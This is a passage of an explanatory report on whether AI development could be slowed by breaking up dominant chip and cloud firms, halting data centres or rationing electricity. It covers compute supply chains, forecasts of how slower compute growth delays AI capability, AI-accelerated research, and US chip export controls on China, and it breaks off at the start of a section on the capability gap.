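# Slowing AI development by breaking up dominant firms or limiting data centers and electricity

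## How AI development depends on chips, electricity and a few large firms

A government could try to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by regulating AI models or by intervening in the industry that builds and runs them. Proposals for intervening in the industry include breaking up the companies that dominate AI chips and cloud computing, halting construction of data centers (the warehouses of computers that run AI), and limiting how much electricity data centers may use. Whether these measures would delay more capable AI, and by how much, depends on which resources AI development needs and who supplies them.

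### The inputs to AI progress

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. Developers also need skilled researchers and engineers to combine these inputs, and money to pay for it all. Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI. It depends on the number and quality of a developer's specialized chips and how long they run. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Recent frontier models took around 10^26 FLOP to train, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research institute Epoch AI. If every person on Earth performed one operation each second, that would take about 400 million years.

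Ostrovsky reports that OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai each used less than a quarter of their research and development compute for final training runs. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. A finished model then needs more compute each time it answers a user, which is called inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference.

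Algorithmic progress, or improvement in methods, can replace some of the chips and electricity AI development needs by letting developers reach the same capability with less compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose inventors had about as much data and compute as their predecessors.

Compute is the input to AI development that governments can most easily regulate, because chips are physical objects that only a handful of companies can make, while anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm. Sastry and colleagues point out that officials can detect large clusters of chips by their size and power draw, measure what they can do, and keep them from particular buyers. They also note that control over compute can fail because algorithms and hardware improve, some dangerous models need little compute, and firms evade the rules.

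### From ASML's machines to a frontier developer

To make the most advanced AI chips, chipmakers need machines that print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, The Edge Singapore reported in October 2025. ASML shipped 48 of them in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. It had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, Gore-Langton reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026). In October 2026 the company warned that its planned supply would still fall short of demand in both years, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026).

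Many of the machines go to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC held a record 72.5% of the contract-manufacturing market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Lehmacher's *Where Does Your AI Actually Run?* cites an estimate that TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips.

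A processor made by TSMC needs fast memory beside it to be used for AI. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked chips that feed data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, held 50% and 33% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures that SamMobile (2026) published. The American company Micron is the third major supplier. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

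Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips and leaves the manufacturing to TSMC. Lehmacher puts Nvidia's share of data center GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, above 90%. That figure overstates Nvidia's dominance in AI because it excludes Google's own chips, called TPUs, which are not GPUs. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* attributes about 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022 to Google, three quarters of it on TPUs. TPUs would then supply nearly a fifth of all AI compute sold in that period. Amazon also has its own line of AI chips, Trainium.

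Nvidia's four or five largest customers have accounted for about half of its data center revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI, which cites the company's disclosures. Most of these customers are hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest fleets of data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

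Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, are at the end of the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, while Google and Meta develop frontier models in data centers they own. Epoch AI measures each developer's compute in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The estimates have wide ranges, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

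These five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were operating worldwide at the time, so the five probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, algorithms that choose advertisements and social media posts, and other kinds of AI such as image generation and biology models. Frontier developers could therefore grow by taking compute from other users, even if the world's total grows slowly.

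### Electricity, construction and money

AI data centers had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Chips account for about 40% of a site's power use, and cooling takes a significant share of the rest. OpenAI's data center capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough to supply roughly 1.5 million American homes.

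Data centers of every kind still consume only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), but their demand is very concentrated geographically and growing fast. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, found that data centers' electricity use rose 17% in 2025, while overall electricity demand rose 3%. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that data centers' consumption will double by 2030 and that consumption at AI-focused sites will triple.

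Developers take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks them through satellite images and building permits. Since mid-2024, the power capacity of whichever site is largest has doubled every ten months. Connecting to the grid is often the slow part, so some companies generate power on site, usually with natural gas. xAI (now SpaceXAI) used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. But the IEA describes shortages of turbines and transformers, and its satellite tracking shows that many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage.

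The price of electricity is unlikely to stop companies from building data centers. Ostrovsky argues that electricity costs little compared with the chips it runs, so a company that can afford the chips can usually pay extra for power. Hardware and buildings cost far more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the hyperscalers would invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI also found that this investment was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which makes the buildout more dependent on lenders and investors.

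Output tends to be limited by whichever of these inputs is scarcest, which economists call the binding constraint. Advanced packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). After TSMC expanded, memory became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. The memory shortage is so severe that customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Processors were easier to get because AI companies could outbid phone and computer makers, whose chips come from the same factories. Epoch AI estimates that four American chip designers bought over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processors.

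As long as the supply of memory limits the number of chips, blocking a few data centers doesn't reduce total compute if the chips can be installed elsewhere. Limits on construction or electricity reduce compute only once finished chips sit idle because they lack a building or a power line.

### Market structure, infrastructure and rules on models

Market-structure interventions change who owns what. A breakup divides one company into several. Structural separation is a legal rule or order that stops one company from owning several stages of a supply chain, such as both a cloud business and a frontier developer. Authorities can also block mergers. These measures leave existing chips and power lines in place. They could slow AI indirectly, by cutting the profits that pay for research and construction or by disrupting work that a single company used to coordinate. They could also speed it up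 by making rival chip sellers compete on price, which would let the same budget buy more compute.

Infrastructure interventions limit data centers or their electricity supply. The bluntest is a moratorium, a legal and usually temporary halt on approving or building data centers. Others restrict new grid connections or ration data centers' electricity. These interventions affect compute more directly than breaking up firms does, but they apply only within the imposing government's jurisdiction, and several stages of the supply chain are in other countries.

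Governments can also regulate models directly, rather than breaking up firms or limiting data centers and electricity. They might require a developer to test a model before release, or forbid certain uses. Some rules work through hardware. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run can start. Such a rule targets the activity that causes concern, whereas a halt on data center construction would affect a frontier training run, a hospital's image-reading software and a social media feed alike.

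### Who wants these measures, and why

Supporters of slowing AI development argue that AI could soon become capable of causing catastrophic harm, through misuse or by escaping human control, and that safety methods and public institutions are not ready. A slower pace would give researchers more time to find and fix dangerous behavior, and governments more time to write enforceable rules. Opponents say that delay postpones AI's benefits and may let less careful developers take the lead.

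Most supporters of breakups and data center halts have aims other than slowing AI. Competition authorities worry that a few firms will lock out rivals. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, warns that concentrated inputs and growing vertical integration may give a handful of companies a decisive advantage, and it suggests that authorities may need to act when exclusive agreements keep rivals from getting compute. People who campaign against data centers worry about electricity bills, local supply and the climate. The evidence on bills is mixed. Ostrovsky reports that states with high concentrations of data centers often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in early 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to the data center buildout.

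These motives shape what a law would do. Having a data center pay for its own power plant addresses complaints about electricity bills without slowing AI's growth. A breakup that makes chips cheaper would meet the goals of competition policy but disappoint anyone who wanted to delay AI.

### How an intervention would have to lower risk

Every proposal to reduce AI risk by these means depends on five steps, each of which can fail: the intervention takes effect, AI developers end up with less compute or money, AI capabilities grow more slowly, society gains time, and the extra time lowers the risk.

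An intervention may never take effect if a court overturns it or lawmakers write in exemptions. If it does take effect, companies may get around it. One way is displacement, in which a restricted activity moves to a place or firm that the restriction does not cover, as when a developer barred from building in one state builds in the next.

Cutting the world's compute might not reduce the amount available to frontier developers. Removing a tenth of the 16 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's higher estimate for the end of 2025 would take away 1.6 million, and users other than the five big developers had about 10 million. Developers with enough money could outbid those users and lose no compute. They could also move chips from inference to research, though they would lose revenue, or get more from each chip through algorithmic progress. Epoch AI notes that even if investment stayed flat,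 the stock of chips could keep growing for years while the chips themselves improved.

Slower growth in capability should push back AI timelines, the expected dates at which AI reaches a stated level. One common measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. But a slowdown in one country causes little delay if developers elsewhere carry on. It may also create a compute overhang, unused room to scale up that allows a sudden jump when the slowdown ends, for instance if chips or money accumulate while construction is halted. The jump would then undo some of the delay.

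The time gained by slowing AI development lowers risk only if people use it. Safety researchers need compute and access to capable models for many of their experiments, so a compute shortage could slow their work too. A developer under financial pressure might also cut its safety teams before it cut back on training its next model.

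## How much delay slower growth in computing power would cause

How long a data center halt or a breakup would delay AI depends largely on how closely capability follows compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, and concludes that if compute grows half as fast, time horizons will grow half as fast. But the paper assumes that compute alone drives algorithmic progress, which is in doubt now that AI systems do research themselves.

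### From compute to time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve that uses this time to predict a model's chance of success. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025.

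Whitfill and colleagues begin with an equation for how a model's time horizon depends on its training:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used to train the model, and A measures the quality of the algorithms. F converts the product of A and C, called effective compute, into a time horizon, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling C.

Another equation describes how algorithms improve:

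dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments, and λ sets how much faster algorithms improve when E rises. β reflects how ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. The number of researchers doesn't appear in the equation because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments, rather than labor, limits research.

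Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate reaches a steady state once A^β grows as fast as E^λ. Algorithms then grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Compute has grown so quickly that the adjustment should take only months.

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research and development compute, the two equations combine into one:

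growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an earlier estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, doubling a developer's research compute would eventually multiply its models' time horizon by about 1.85, through both bigger training runs and better algorithms.

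Growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it has stayed constant, because both time horizons and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025.

### Converting slower growth into delay

Suppose compute has been growing 4x a year, and a new law halves its logarithmic growth rate for one year. Compute then doubles that year (two years of doubling give 4x). At the end of the year, developers have the compute they would otherwise have had six months earlier. If growth then returns to 4x a year, they stay six months behind, unless chips or money that piled up during the slowdown let them catch up. Algorithms take a few months to adjust, so their delay appears later, but it also comes to six months.

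More generally, the delay equals the length of the slowdown times the fraction of growth lost. A year with no growth in compute delays later milestones by a year. Permanently halving growth doubles the wait for every later milestone, so a capability that was two years away becomes four years away. This holds however fast time horizons grow, as long as they grow in proportion to compute.

A developer whose compute is growing fast can make up for a one-time loss of chips fairly quickly. If compute grows 4x a year, replacing a tenth of it takes about four weeks of normal growth, and replacing half takes six months. At 3x a year, the delays would be about five weeks and seven and a half months.

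### Evidence from Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models that share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. They used two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and inferred most time horizons from benchmark scores. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope for both families.

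With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (the shared-slope R²). The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which uses extra compute inefficiently. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 94.9%.

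The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. Some flattening remained after the adjustment. When they included this flattening in their forecast, the delays grew because each further gain in time horizon took more compute than the last. The forecast delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

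Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the slope is constant. In its reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AIs, tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Lengthening an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A slope estimated from models with short time horizons could overstate how much extra compute lengthens time horizons later.

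### The forecast and what has happened since

To see what a real slowdown might do, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. They assumed that after 2030 growth would continue at its 2029–2030 rate.

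In the forecast, AI completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because models reach any given task length later at 80% reliability, so more of the progress has to happen after growth in computing power slows.

Since then, time horizons have grown faster than the forecast assumed. The original trend, which METR (2026) dated from 2019 to 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling about every 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. It also lists a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that METR added in February 2026. If the 129-day doubling continued from Opus 4.6, AI would reach one-month tasks (about 167 hours of work) at 50% reliability around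 the middle of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins.

The best models could complete tasks of only three to four hours with 80% reliability. At the same doubling time, they would reach one-month tasks during 2028, about when OpenAI expected its compute growth to slow. A slowdown that started then would delay these milestones much less than Whitfill and colleagues forecast, though it would still delay later ones.

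These are extrapolations beyond what METR can measure well. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Metavert adds that on tasks of that length, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that METR's scoring had counted as successes. The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times, however, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

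In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new METR assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

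Everyday research may be harder for AI than METR's tasks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work, which implies an OpenAI estimate of about 12 minutes. If Naam is right, AI that can do a month of ordinary research is still far off, and slower compute growth would have more time to delay it.

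Some of the slowdown that a government might impose could happen anyway, in which case a law would add less delay than a comparison with past growth suggests. Epoch AI projected in June that hyperscalers would raise their investment by at least 30% in 2027. If the performance each dollar buys also improves by about 30% a year, they would buy at least 1.7 times as much compute as the year before. By comparison, OpenAI's data center capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. Frontier developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips, but not indefinitely.

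### If labor drives algorithmic progress

Whitfill and colleagues also added human researchers to their equation for algorithms. They used estimates for OpenAI in which labor has about twice the weight of experimental compute and staff numbers grow 1.6x a year. With researchers included, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Labor made little difference because the number of researchers had been growing much more slowly than compute.

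The result changes more if algorithmic progress depends on labor alone and doesn't need compute. Suppose that training compute grows 4x a year and that algorithms improve 3.5x a year, which is Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, with a confidence interval of about 2x to 37x. Effective compute then grows 14x a year. Halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute, from 4x to 2x a year, reduces this to 2 × 3.5 = 7x a year. On a logarithmic scale, progress continues at about 74% of its former speed, so each year of halved compute growth delays progress by about three months. Even a complete freeze in compute growth would delay progress by only about six months per year.

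AI can now supply some of that labor, which makes the assumption about compute decisive. Human research staff grow slowly because companies have to hire people. AI labor can grow much faster because each new model can be better at research than the last, and so help find the algorithms for an even better one. Some researchers think this loop could become strong enough for AI to improve faster and faster without additional chips, which is known as a software-only intelligence explosion. Limits on data centers would do little to stop it. But if experiments need ever more compute, even a very large AI workforce would be idle much of the time for lack of chips.

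The equations give a rough idea of how strong the loop must be for algorithmic progress to accelerate. If AI labor grows in proportion to A while experimental compute stays fixed, labor's weight in research times λ/β must be greater than 1. With the OpenAI figures, this product is 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64, so progress would gradually slow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites higher values, from 1.2 to 1.9, for a similar ratio in three subfields of AI research. Those would be enough for acceleration if compute for experiments weren't a constraint.

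### Whether compute limits AI doing AI research

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. When it is close to zero, each input is of little use without the other, like trucks and drivers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for compute and labor in AI research and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, labor could readily replace compute. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity fell to about zero, so more labor would achieve little without more compute. Which model is right depends on whether researchers can test ideas on small AI models or have to test them at close to full scale. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on research compute and wages and could not settle the question.

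METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining on a combined index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

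Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that growth in research labor accelerated over this period, but growth in compute did not. If compute had tightly limited research, the extra labor would have made little difference. Davidson concludes that this rules out strong versions of the bottleneck theory, but that compute could still become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers couldn't discover or use them without bigger training runs.

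The finding is evidence against the assumption that compute alone drives algorithmic progress, since if that were true, progress should not have sped up until compute growth did. But when METR included models from all developers, the speedup was 1.4 times instead of 1.9. Part of the speedup also came from reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and that boost may not recur. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but the redactions cover its analysis of bottlenecks.

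In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much extra labor the speedup would have taken. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Because better algorithms are only one source of progress, they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace without faster compute growth. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, labor would have to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra puts the current figure at roughly 10, since the easy ideas now run out sooner, and reports that Anthropic employees informally put their own speedup at about 12. In this model, halving the compute available for experiments would immediately slow algorithmic progress by about 29%.

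Direct measurements of AI's help with research are consistent with a large increase in labor, but they provide less evidence about compute. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a 1.8x speedup. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that agents at OpenAI do three days of work for each day that human researchers do. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautions that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't speed up by as much as such figures.

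The table compares the delay from halving compute growth for one year under different assumptions. The second row uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate. The other figures are illustrative and assume that compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3.5x a year. The last row assumes that AI has since doubled the overall pace of progress, entirely through better algorithms.

| What drives algorithmic progress | Speed of progress during the year | Delay |
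|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 50% of normal | 6 months |
| Compute and human researchers | 55% | about 5.5 months |
| Labor alone | 74% | about 3 months |
| Labor alone, after AI has doubled the pace | 87% | about 1.5 months |

The last two rows probably understate the delay, because AI systems that do research also run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute for running these AI researchers, for their experiments, and for training new models, and a shortage of any of them could hold back progress. A limit on data centers would reduce all three. Developers could partly compensate by making their AI researchers more efficient. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology lets the same chips do more research and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do, though that share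 never reaches zero.

### How much compute past innovations needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each innovation, he estimated the computing operations and hardware used for the experiments in the original publication.

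Many of the innovations needed very little computing power. Every model in the paper that introduced the Transformer was trained on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computing operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run. Some of these nine did need many chips at once, such as ZeRO, a method for dividing a model among processors, which took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

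Barnett then asked which of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on computing power. A limit of eight H100s per project would have allowed about half of them, as would a limit set at the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Barnett thinks slowing AI progress somewhat for safety is likely worthwhile, but he concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He expects the same of US controls on chip exports to rival countries.

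Barnett may underestimate the role of compute. Published papers leave out failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the successful ones, and often leave out later tests at larger scale. His catalog also excludes methods that companies keep secret and everything developers do after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully and looked for ideas that needed less compute to test.

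Barnett's study also measures how large a project had to be, whereas Whitfill and colleagues modeled how fast discoveries arrive. A developer with fewer chips may still have enough for any one experiment, but it can run fewer of them at a time. Google DeepMind has the equivalent of more than a million H100s, so no breakup or construction halt would bring it close to a cap of eight, but it might still have to try fewer ideas each month.

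Developing algorithmic innovations also takes more computing power each year. The hardware used grew about 2.1x a year, and among innovations that needed a significant number of operations (FLOP), that number grew about 2.5x a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that need significant computation will take around 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at those levels could slow algorithmic progress. The caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025, so they would mostly affect universities and small companies unless governments also applied them to large developers.

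### Moving compute from users to research

A developer short of compute can protect its research by shifting compute away from users. For example, if it devotes 40% of its compute to research and 60% to users, raising the research share to 60% gives its researchers 1.5 times as much compute. If compute normally triples every year, that increase equals about four and a half months of growth. If the developer's total compute then began to take two years to triple, its research compute would still stay above the old trend for almost nine months.

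The developer can do this only once. Raising research's share of compute from 60% to 100% would provide another 1.67x, but it would leave no compute for customers. A developer that already devotes more of its compute to research also has less room to reallocate, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI already used about half its compute for research in 2025.

A developer can move research compute from experiments to final training runs. If it uses a quarter of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments, cutting experiments by a third would let it double the size of those runs. The shortage might then have no visible effect on its next model, but it would hold back later ones, because fewer experiments mean fewer improvements in algorithms.

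Raising research's share of compute from 40% to 60% would also reduce revenue, because it takes away a third of the compute that serves customers. A developer might recover some of that revenue by raising prices, or by dropping free users first. But revenue helps pay for future chips, as Todd (2026) notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025. A company that gives up part of that growth to protect its research this year may be able to afford less compute the next. OpenAI and Anthropic would be affected sooner than Google or Meta, which can pay for AI research out of their advertising profits.

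## US chip export controls on China as a test of restricted computing power

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls are the largest deliberate attempt so far to hold back a country's AI by limiting its compute. They are meant to keep China behind the United States, not to slow AI everywhere. As long as the supply of memory limits how many AI chips can be made, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China probably goes to a customer elsewhere.

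### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the export rules, banned sales to China of Nvidia's best chips at the time, the A100 and H100, and of advanced chipmaking equipment. The ban also covered chips that foreign manufacturers such as TSMC make with American technology. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the computing power but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. BIS blocked those in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024, BIS also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory.

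The US then both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip.

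By then China's government had become an obstacle too. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay critical of the controls, reports that it required Chinese companies to get approval before buying H200s, and that remarks by the US commerce secretary in 2026 suggested Nvidia had sold none.

On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers need a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is based in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses for 18 months, though officials disputed whether this gap in the rules had ever existed.

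Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries' data centers. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for chips that the seller knows will go to a data center providing Chinese companies with more compute than about 760 H100s. Data centers already above that threshold have 90 days to obtain a license, according to Morrison Foerster. Most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also require a license, because BIS considers those countries likely transit points. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads* (2026). Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States enforces the rule.

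### How much compute China has

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors stricter enforcement, estimates in *Why America Wins* that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. There is no reliable count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute without something like a requirement for sellers to identify their customers.

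China's own chips add relatively little computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The full report from Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

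One of China's largest AI data centers, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, shows how this affects a single site. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the buildings' power capacity from the type, size and number of cooling units, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimate that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the compute at the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

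Horinger reached this size in August 2026, two years after the world's largest site had 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. A few Chinese sites may be larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by TikTok's developer ByteDance, has 123,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger should reach 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

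Chinese developers also rent chips outside China through foreign cloud services. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented compute at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds Huawei's entire output for the year. Both estimates predate the November rule, which could remove much of this supply if BIS enforces it.

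Smuggling is harder to measure. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents compute in Southeast Asia to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Singapore has investigated it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links to an exclusive report of more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China connected with Megaspeed's former head. At about $40,000 per chip, $7 billion would buy around 175,000 B300s, a recent Nvidia model, or 440,000 H100-equivalents. The mix of chips sold isn't public, and some of the sales may have been legal.

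### The gap in capability

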